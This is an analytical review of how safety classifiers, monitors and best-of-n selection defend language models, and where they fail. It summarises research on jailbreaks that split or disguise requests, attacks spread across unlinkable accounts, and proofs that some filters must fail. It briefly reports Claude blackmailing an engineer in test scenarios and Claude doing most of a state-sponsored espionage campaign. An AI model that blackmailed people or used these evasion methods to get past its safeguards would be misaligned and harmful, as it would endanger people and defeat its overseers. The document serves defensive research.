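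When training a model to give advice in a chat also changes how it acts alone with tools, the model has learned more than a lookup table of responses. This transfer is also easier to understand than the failure of training examples that resemble the test. An example that shows only the right action is compatible with many lessons, including a narrow one about that kind of scenario, whereas an explanation rules most of them out. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this ambiguity by showing that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they learned from beforehand.

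But nobody in these scenarios was searching for a way to make the model fail, so the experiments are better evidence about unfamiliar situations than about jailbreaks. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. They cite one of their own products, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a warning. It had trained on scenarios like the test and almost never resorted to blackmail in them, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations less like the test.

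Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, come closer to testing jailbreaks. They had AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten kinds of failure, including compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the fixes did not reduce the models' other abilities. This is good evidence that post-training can generalize beyond its training examples. However, researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, and attackers can exploit others.

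Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about the constitution improved a model's behaviour and that the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a different set of documents tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests of conversations and agents. The documents and the models both differed, so it isn't clear which explains the disagreement.

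In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on interpretability at Anthropic, which had published the advice results seven months earlier. The remark comes from a statement of research priorities and is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. It still deserves weight because it reflects experience with production models, while the experiments in which training transferred well used a small number of carefully built datasets. The remark is compatible with those experiments, since some training does transfer a long way, but developers usually find out which training does by testing the finished model, and those tests have gaps.

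### Accidents and adversaries

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, think that much of the alarm about jailbreaks rests on a mistaken expectation about what refusals can do. They argue that alignment is good for stopping models from producing offensive text for people who had not asked for it, and that it has largely solved that problem. GPT-3 could produce such text in response to an innocuous opening phrase. Meta withdrew its Galactica model within days, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it tended to produce biased nonsense. A ChatGPT user now has to go out of their way to get offensive text.

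Narayanan and colleagues call alignment pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. A government can train its own model, and a scammer can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open-weight one. These attackers don't need to jailbreak ChatGPT, so it makes little difference to them whether they can. Narayanan and colleagues would rather strengthen what they target, such as social media platforms and software with security flaws.

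That leaves casual misuse, for example by a teenager who wants help bullying a classmate. Such people use finished products and won't install and modify a model. The company behind the product can watch for known attacks and ban accounts, so refusals only have to make misuse more trouble than it is worth. Narayanan and colleagues compare this to content moderation on social media, where individual failures are common and usually minor, rather than to software security, where one failure can be catastrophic. They make an exception for assistants with access to private data, such as a user's email. One malicious message might be enough to steal that data, so they call relying mainly on alignment in such cases "extremely dubious".

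This answers the coverage argument well for chatbots. Training that covers most of what people naturally ask protects most users, and the unusual prompts that LeCun worries about come largely from people trying to break the system. Narayanan and colleagues also say that aligned models have some ability to recognise harmful uses their developers had not considered, which a lookup table could not do.

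Their case against using alignment to stop determined attackers is less general than they make it sound, because it assumes that the attacker can get equally good help elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable for scams and disinformation, where, as they say, an older open-weight model is good enough, but less so when the best closed models can do things that open ones can't. An attacker who wants those abilities has to get past the safeguards, so making that slow and expensive has some value even if it remains possible.

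Autonomous agents also make it harder to separate accidental from intentional harm. Nobody in Anthropic's scenarios asked Claude to blackmail the engineer, so by this division the blackmail was an accident of the kind alignment is supposed to prevent, but safety training designed for conversations did not stop it. Narayanan and colleagues partly acknowledge this, saying that a narrowly technical approach is probably not enough for autonomous agents and that alignment will matter more as systems gain autonomy.

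## How input and output filters work and where they fail

An input or output filter typically gives text a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. If a user's chemistry question scores above the developer's threshold, the system blocks it before it reaches the model. Otherwise the model begins to answer, and the output filter scores the answer in the same way. A jailbreak that gets past the input filter can still fail at the output filter, because the answer has to contain harmful information in a form the attacker can use.

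Anthropic has described its filters in unusual detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a pair of filters meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported ways around those filters and presented a successor that uses less compute.

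### Training a classifier from written rules

Training a classifier requires many correctly labeled examples of harmful and harmless text. Sharma and colleagues generate most of theirs from a list of plain-language rules, which they call a constitution (separate from the one that describes how Claude should behave). The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other models translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks and invent new attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless queries and fine-tune a language model to distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

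The rules about permitted content are meant to limit over-refusal. If a classifier's training data included chemistry only in harmful examples, it could learn to block chemistry in general. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight input filter that uses the same approach, with rules that protect journalism, victim support and legal discussion of dangerous subjects.

When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate new data and retrain the filter without changing the main model. But the filter still learns from examples, so it can miss unfamiliar text, just as refusal training can. It also blocks only what the rules cover, so a filter for chemical weapons won't stop a request for ransomware.

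### Checking an answer as the model writes it

Users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. An output filter that waits for the complete answer has all the context but delays the response. A filter that checks every token can intervene immediately, but it has to classify unfinished text. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking each sentence before releasing it, arguing that token-by-token filters give unstable verdicts and many false alarms.

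After each token, Anthropic's output filter predicts the probability p that the full answer will be harmful. The training penalty for that prediction is −log p if the full answer is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. This is a problem when two answers share an opening paragraph and only one of them later becomes harmful. If both are equally common in the training data, the filter minimizes its penalty on the shared paragraph by predicting 0.5, even though that paragraph contains nothing harmful.

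Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem in their newer classifiers by giving most weight to the tokens where the predicted harm is highest. Training then barely penalizes the classifier for rating the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer. This matches how the filter works in use, since one alarm ends the answer. They also average the scores over 16 tokens in training, so that a single odd word is less likely to set off the filter.

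*FreoStream* (2026) attributes both over-refusal on sensitive subjects and missed jailbreaks to checking an answer before it is complete. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers, and two existing filters tended to stop the answers before that point. The researchers suspect that these filters react to keywords. But all 300 answers did become harmful, so stopping them early was correct. Early stopping would be a fault only if the same words also stopped harmless answers. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) treats early stopping as the goal and reports that a filter trained to forecast harm missed fewer unsafe answers than a comparable one trained to find where the harm begins.

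### Thresholds and false alarms

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two filters and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary multi-turn conversations. An earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

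Even a filter with a very low rate of false alarms will mostly flag harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are harmful, and that a filter catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 1,000 harmless requests, so only 10 of its 1,010 flags are right, or about 1 in 100. In general, the share of flags that are right is

hR / (hR + (1 − h)F)

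where h is the share of requests that are harmful, R is the share of those that the filter catches and F is the share of harmless requests that it flags. For half the flags to be right in this example, F would have to fall to 0.001%, a hundredth of its starting value.

A developer might accept about 100 false alarms for each real one if a false alarm only blocks an answer and a real one could involve a chemical weapon. Banning users on the same evidence would be indefensible. It is better to use a doubtful flag to trigger a closer check. If a second classifier examines the 1,010 flagged requests, keeps the flags on all 10 harmful ones and clears 99% of the others, half of the remaining flags are correct. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both react to the same words, the second will repeat most of the first one's errors.

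### Tests of the 2025 classifiers

The best-known results for the 2025 classifiers come from two versions of the system. Human attackers tested the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and 183 people made serious attempts over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The best report contained five answers with detail similar to that model's.

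The later version was practical to deploy, but its main test was automated. With safety training alone, 86% of synthetic jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4% when the filters were added. The filters increased computation by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, although the effect on chemistry questions was more noticeable.

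Another comparison measured each layer's contribution on a sample of prompts from the human test. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate only to 14%, an input filter lowered it to 2%, and adding an output filter lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because the attackers had reworded the questions so much that the answers were often no longer harmful.

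Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that 339 participants in a public challenge in February 2025 spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by a system of this kind. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the seventh, one of them using a universal jailbreak.

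The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout. A real attacker might have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked. Even so, the challenge is a better guide to what determined people can do than the 4.4% figure, which comes from attacks that did not adapt to the filters during the test.

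### How the 2026 system became cheaper

Cunningham and colleagues found that the 2025 filters were vulnerable because each examined only one side of the conversation. An attacker could spread a request through a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Some of these attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may receive a worse answer, but the gap between the two scores suggests that somebody could find an attack that weakens the model less.

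The researchers' remedy was an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the old pair of filters because a larger model checked every answer. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which uses about a third as much compute and passes roughly 10% of traffic to the large one. The pair therefore uses about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute the large one would need to check everything. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because a flag only leads to a second check. Together with a more efficient implementation, this arrangement cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4.

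The small classifier now accounted for 77% of the filtering computation, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. A probe multiplies activations that the main model has already computed by learned weights and adds up the results. For a typical open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system blocks or allows those exchanges based on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe's errors overlap less with the larger classifier's than a second separate classifier's errors do, so combining the two improves accuracy as well as reducing computation.

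| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 3.5 | 0.050% |

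A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic and refuses 87% fewer harmless queries than the original. That comparison uses the 0.38% from 2025, but the table shows that Anthropic's later version of the old design had already brought refusals down to 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new architecture.

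The savings are well established, but the evidence of greater robustness is weaker because the attackers found so few vulnerabilities. If the first and last systems in the table were equally robust and attackers found vulnerabilities at random, a result at least as favourable to the last one would still occur about 15% of the time. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found no universal jailbreak. But paid attackers had found none for the version with two separate classifiers either, and Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested, which is another reason not to treat a failed search as proof of robustness.

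### A proof that some filters must fail

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, for some models, even a better filter of the same size could not catch everything. They presented the paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, after first circulating it in 2025 as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

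The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. In the classic version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. If r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, the ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, divide 2¹⁰ by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴, which is also 16. With very large primes, this quicker method remains easy for whoever chose them, but cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, however many processors they have. Ball and colleagues assume that such puzzles exist, along with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

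#### Input filters

A program that writes ordinary prompts uses random numbers to choose each token. Ball and colleagues replace those numbers with a time-lock puzzle and an encrypted harmful request, which look random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle. They also construct a language model that recovers the puzzle and the encrypted request from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. On ordinary prompts, this model almost always behaves normally. An input filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Any user can trigger the harmful behaviour without sharing a secret with the model's developer. Ball and colleagues prove a related result for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

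#### Output filters

The theorem about output filters applies even to filters that run for longer than the model, but it relies on a different notion of harm, in which recognising a harmful answer takes more computation than the model or the filter can perform. For example, a complicated business plan might have bad effects that appear only years later. Ball and colleagues construct a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. They acknowledge that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise.

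#### What the theorems leave open

Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs computing resources comparable to the model's, as well as access to its weights and architecture. The abstract of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* concludes more broadly that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". In *Lecture 18*, a set of notes from an MIT lecture, Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain why a stronger filter wouldn't easily solve the problem. If developers could trust a filter as capable as the model, they could use it in place of the model. Otherwise, they would have to align the filter too. This argument slightly overstates the difficulty, because a filter outputs only a score and can't write instructions for a weapon, although it can still make the wrong decision.

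The theorems are worst-case results. Gluch and colleagues say the theorems don't show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken, because the model in the proof was built to decode hidden requests. The results matter much more to a regulator who has to filter a model without being able to inspect it than to a company filtering a model it trained itself.

The conclusion about resources is also stronger than the proof supports. If the model can take t steps in sequence, the theorem about input filters only rules out filters limited to fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and t a trillion, the theorem would rule out filters limited to about a million steps. A filter allowed a hundredth as many steps as the model would have 10 billion, so the theorem would not rule it out.

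The theorem about input filters also does not apply to a system that checks outputs as well. If the model decodes a hidden request and answers it in plain language, an output filter can check the answer. A filter can learn to recognise some harms, such as instructions for making a known chemical weapon, without simulating the future. Anthropic's probe avoids the assumptions in another way, by using the model's activations. It requires far less compute than the model because it reuses the model's computation. Anthropic's results therefore fit Ball and colleagues' case for access to a model's internals better than their case for equal resources.

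Their experiments show that ordinary filters can have a milder form of the weakness. Of 1,097 jailbreak prompts, 34% got past Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters) and 79% got past ShieldGemma (2 billion). When the researchers disguised the prompts so that reading them took extra work, between 66% and 88% got past Llama Guard 2. Both filters date from 2024 and are much smaller than the best models, and the disguises were simple ones rather than real time-lock puzzles. A developer can train a filter to block text that looks encoded, as Sharma and colleagues did, but the filter then also blocks some harmless puzzles and code. The prompts in the proof would get past such a filter because they look ordinary, but only a model built to decode them would find the hidden request.

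### Harm that no single answer reveals

Some harmful tasks consist of parts that are harmless by themselves. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes direct harm, where one message is enough, from harm spread over a sequence of requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who obtain remote jobs under false identities. They ask a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, just as honest applicants do. Even a perfect filter that checks each message separately would have to let these requests through.

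Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argued that jailbreak tests overlook this risk because they check only whether a model gives a forbidden answer. They instead measured how much information about hazardous subjects a second, weaker model gained from the first model's permitted answers. On biology questions, splitting the task leaked about twice as much information as a standard jailbreak when Mistral 7B was the weaker model. It also triggered the filters less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. The researchers prove that any defence that limits such leaks must also make the model less useful to honest users, because attackers and honest users want the same facts.

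Attackers have already used this approach. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes an operation against about thirty organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group split the work into small tasks that looked innocent, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of it. The attackers broke into a small number of the targets. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in September 2025 and spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it identified them.

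#### Monitoring groups of requests

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that looks for such campaigns across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with earlier requests on similar subjects, whoever sent them. When a group has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model is used to check whether its most suspicious conversations, taken together, belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic never needs this last step and has almost no delay.

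At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack that split a task within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, a new monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations, while the standard monitor caught 75% and flagged 2.7%. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, and both flagged about 1.5% of harmless conversations. A large service probably has a much higher proportion of harmless traffic, and flagging 1.5% of it would mean 15,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

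The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same prompt from different accounts. Brown and colleagues say the monitor helps but does not solve the problem, since a careful attacker can make the parts of a task look unrelated.

#### When the service cannot link the accounts

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines an attacker who splits a harmful request into parts and sends each from an account that the service cannot link to the others. Honest users ask for the same parts, and the service cannot observe who will combine the answers. If honest users ask from established accounts, the service can be stricter with new ones. But if they also use new accounts that look just like the attacker's, the service has to treat both groups alike.

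Each task in Sun and colleagues' benchmark needs about four parts. If a filter blocks each request for such a part independently with probability b, the attacker gets all four with probability (1 − b)⁴. Blocking 1% of these requests still lets 96% of attacks succeed. To stop half of the attacks, the filter would have to block 16% of the requests, and it would block honest ones at the same rate. If the attacker can then try each part a second time, the success rate rises to 90%.

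Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same parts. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

These results are much worse than Brown and colleagues' because the benchmark matches every part of an attack with honest requests for the same thing, whereas the attacks Brown and colleagues studied left similarities that the monitor could find. How often real attacks resemble either case is unknown. Sun and colleagues say that to stop the harder kind, a service needs something beyond the text of the requests, such as reliable proof of identity, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people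 use the answers. Strong identity checks would reduce access and privacy for honest users and would not reveal which parts an attacker got from another company's model.

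## Generating many candidates and keeping the best

When a filter blocks an answer, the user gets a refusal or a weaker model's attempt. Choosing among several candidates could give the user a better answer if one of them is both safe and useful. In best-of-n, the system samples n candidates independently and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. The scorer is often a reward model like those that developers train for RLHF. Because the language model's weights don't change, a developer can apply a new standard just by replacing the scorer.

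Developers use the method for quality as well as safety. In programming, for example, the system can write many programs and keep one that behaves correctly. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), in several fields where a computer can check the answers, the share of problems that at least one candidate solves grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But a correct candidate helps only if the scorer picks it. For safety, the developer wants a scorer that ranks harmful answers below refusals and harmless answers.

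In the 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that language models can reason only in a very simple way, by generating many hypotheses and selecting the best. He called this "incredibly wasteful", because the model has to run for every candidate, and said it would be far more efficient to improve one answer step by step by following a gradient. He was talking about reasoning, but the objection applies just as well to safety. He also said that developers use reward models only for training, but OpenAI's WebGPT had already used one to choose among finished answers in 2021.

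### What n candidates buy

The compute needed to generate n candidates grows in proportion to n, while the benefits grow much more slowly. The table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that no two candidates tie.

| Candidates (n) | Generation cost | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of beating a single answer | KL divergence from the original model, at most |
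|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.03 | 80% | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 16 | 1.77 | 94.1% | 1.84 nats |
| 100 | 100 | 2.51 | 99.0% | 3.62 nats |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.25 | 99.9% | 5.93 nats |

Going from 4 candidates to 16 raises the expected best score by 0.74 standard deviations. Raising it by the same amount again takes 84 more candidates, for a total of 100. LeCun's criticism is therefore much fairer when applied to generating 100 candidates than to generating 4.

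The best of n sampled answers has an n/(n + 1) chance of outscoring a single other answer. If the system samples n + 1 answers and sets one aside as the rival, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the rival wins one time in n + 1. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that ties can only lower this figure. The same scorer is used to choose the best answer and to compare it with the rival, so the figure doesn't show that people would agree.

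The last column measures how far selection moves the system from the original model, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. To derive it, rank all possible answers from worst to best and give each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a single sample is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n samples lands at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1) log u. For the winning answer log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is

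log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because a model can write the same answer more than once. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the scorer prefers the second. However large n is, the divergence stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.93 at n = 1,024. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar bounds for other measures of divergence.

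A small divergence helps preserve the model's other abilities, because the system still answers much as the original model would. But it limits what selection can do for safety. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n, so best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. In the earlier RLHF example, tuning multiplied the odds of a safe answer by about 22,000.

Selection removes harmful answers very well when safe ones are common but poorly when they are rare. If the scorer always ranks safe answers above harmful ones, best-of-16 returns a harmful answer only when all sixteen candidates are harmful. When each candidate independently has a 50% chance of being harmful, this happens on average once in 65,536 requests. When the chance is 99%, it happens in 85% of requests.

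### When a jailbreak makes acceptable answers rare

A successful jailbreak changes the distribution from which all the candidates come. Suppose it leaves 1% of them acceptable, whether as refusals or as harmless answers. Pu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Regenerative Decoding*, give the number of samples needed for at least one acceptable answer as

ln(1/δ) / p

where p is the share of acceptable candidates and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. With p at 1% and δ at 5%, the system needs about 300 candidates. Even this assumes that every jailbroken prompt leaves 1%. If the average of 1% conceals many prompts with no acceptable candidates at all, more sampling won't help with those.

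When the goal is safety, a developer can avoid most of this extra sampling by having the system return a standard refusal whenever no candidate scores above some threshold, instead of waiting for the model to refuse. The scorer then works as an output filter, and its errors matter more than the number of candidates.

Suppose the scorer passes 95% of acceptable candidates and 1% of harmful ones. Out of 10,000 candidates for the jailbroken prompt, 100 are acceptable and 95 of these pass, while 9,900 are harmful and 99 of these pass. If the system samples until a candidate passes, 51% of the answers it returns are harmful. Beirami and colleagues show that the average number of samples this takes is one divided by the pass rate, or about 52 here. Limiting the number of samples changes the result considerably.

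| Most samples allowed | User gets a harmful answer | User gets an acceptable answer from the model | System returns a standard refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 2.8% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 13.7% | 13.2% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% |
| No limit | 51.0% | 49.0% | 0% |

When the system should refuse a request, each extra sample is another chance for something harmful to pass the scorer, and the user gains nothing, since a standard refusal would do just as well. To bring the harmful share down to 1% with no limit on samples, the scorer would have to pass only about one harmful candidate in 10,000, a hundredth of the rate assumed here.

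Extra samples do help on ordinary requests, where the scorer sometimes rejects a good answer by mistake. The system can't be sure whether a request is ordinary or a jailbreak, but repeated rejections are strong evidence of a jailbreak. If 99% of candidates are acceptable on an ordinary request, the same scorer rejects about 6% of them. Suppose one request in a thousand is a jailbreak of the kind described. After one rejection, the chance that the request is a jailbreak is 1.6%. After two it is 21%, and after three it is 82%. If the system stopped after three rejected samples, it would wrongly refuse about one ordinary request in 5,000. The scorer would probably make the same mistake repeatedly on a harmless question that looks alarming, so the real rate of over-refusal would be higher.

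Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, measured how false acceptances increase with more candidates. They trained a model with 270 million parameters to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a separate sentiment classifier as the ground truth. On 1,000 test prompts, the average quality of the chosen review rose with the number of candidates, but so did the number of unacceptable reviews that the scorer rated as acceptable, from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32.

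Rho and Lee blame part of the problem on how developers train reward models. A rater who has to choose the better of two answers doesn't indicate whether either is good enough, so a reward model trained on these choices can only identify the least bad candidate. They let their simulated rater reject both answers. The reward model could then learn a score whose zero point separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

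Rho and Lee also raised the pass mark as the number of candidates grew. If 90% of single candidates on difficult prompts score below zero, the best of 32 will still usually score above zero through luck or a scoring error. They therefore set the mark so that the best of 32 fails it as often as a single candidate fails at zero, which here means the 99.7th percentile of scores. When they split the candidates into two batches of 16 and checked after each, false acceptances fell from 210 to 63, while average quality dropped only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. They tested this on positive film reviews, but the adjustment depends only on the distribution of scores, so a developer could also use it with a safety scorer.

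### Selecting the scorer's mistakes

Choosing the highest-scoring answer favors answers that the scorer overrates as well as good ones. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error that varies just as much. Half of the advantage of the best-scoring answer out of sixteen then comes from the error, and its true quality is 1.25 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.77 if the scores had no error. In this simple case, adding candidates still improves true quality, but more slowly than it raises the top score.

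Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of truth because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the larger model. As they selected harder for a smaller model's score, the larger model's score rose at first and then fell. Independent, well-behaved errors could not have caused this fall, so some of the errors must have been larger or more frequent among the extreme answers that selection favours.

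For best-of-n, the true score followed

R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted for each scorer. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data gave higher true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the scorers were barely better than chance.

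The formula also implies that over-optimisation does its damage slowly. The true score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, if the true score peaked at 1,000 candidates, selection would not do worse than no selection until about 50 billion. Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that point, but it suggests that for ordinary requests and practical numbers of candidates, over-optimisation mostly wastes candidates. However, the formula describes an average, and a single harmful answer with a mistakenly high score can still be selected at a much smaller n.

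Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove results for individual prompts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-n falls short of the best achievable quality by at most

C/n + ε√n

where ε is the scorer's typical error on the original model's answers to the prompt, and C measures how rare good answers are. The first term falls as n rises, because the system becomes more likely to find a good answer. The second term rises, because the system also becomes more likely to find one that the scorer overrates. Quadrupling n cuts the first term to a quarter and doubles the second. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the second kind of loss really occurs, so this is not just a weakness of the proof.

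In the jailbreak example, where 1% of candidates are acceptable, C is 100, compared with about 1 for an ordinary request. The value of n that balances the two terms is about twenty times as large for the jailbreak, so a developer who fixes n in advance will choose the wrong value for one kind of request or the other. Huang and colleagues also prove that when C is 100, there are cases in which no selection method can get closer to the best achievable quality than 2.5 times the scorer's error.

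Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism, which sets a cut-off score and chooses at random among the answers above it, weighting each by how far its score exceeds the cut-off. An answer that beats the cut-off by 3 points is three times as likely to be chosen as one that beats it by 1 point, whereas best-of-n would always choose the higher-scoring answer. This limits how much one badly overrated answer can gain. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic method did not lose accuracy. Huang and colleagues prove that the method's quality can't fall below a certain level however many candidates it uses. That level still depends on the scorer's error, so the method can't compensate for a scorer that fails to detect the harm.

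More training data for the scorer should help, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's experiment, using a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true scores and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to select from up to 8,192 candidates. They found that the best achievable gain in true score grows with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the scorer's training data. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raised √log M by only 40%. The √log M curve fitted the results very closely, although for the smallest scorers log M fitted about as well.

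Their theory also implies, as a rough rule, that there is little to gain from raising n far above the number of relevant comparisons the scorer learned from. For an unfamiliar jailbreak that number may be close to zero, even if the scorer learned from hundreds of thousands of comparisons on other subjects. Selection then has the same weakness as refusal training and filters. Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of the reweighting that RLHF performs, so the problem lies in the scorer rather than in best-of-n.

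### Stopping early

Earlier in the interview, LeCun complained that a language model spends the same amount of computation on each token whether a question is easy or impossible. Best-of-n with a fixed n has a similar fault. If n is sixteen, it generates sixteen answers even when the first is good enough. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) presents a method that checks after each answer whether generating another is worth the extra computation.

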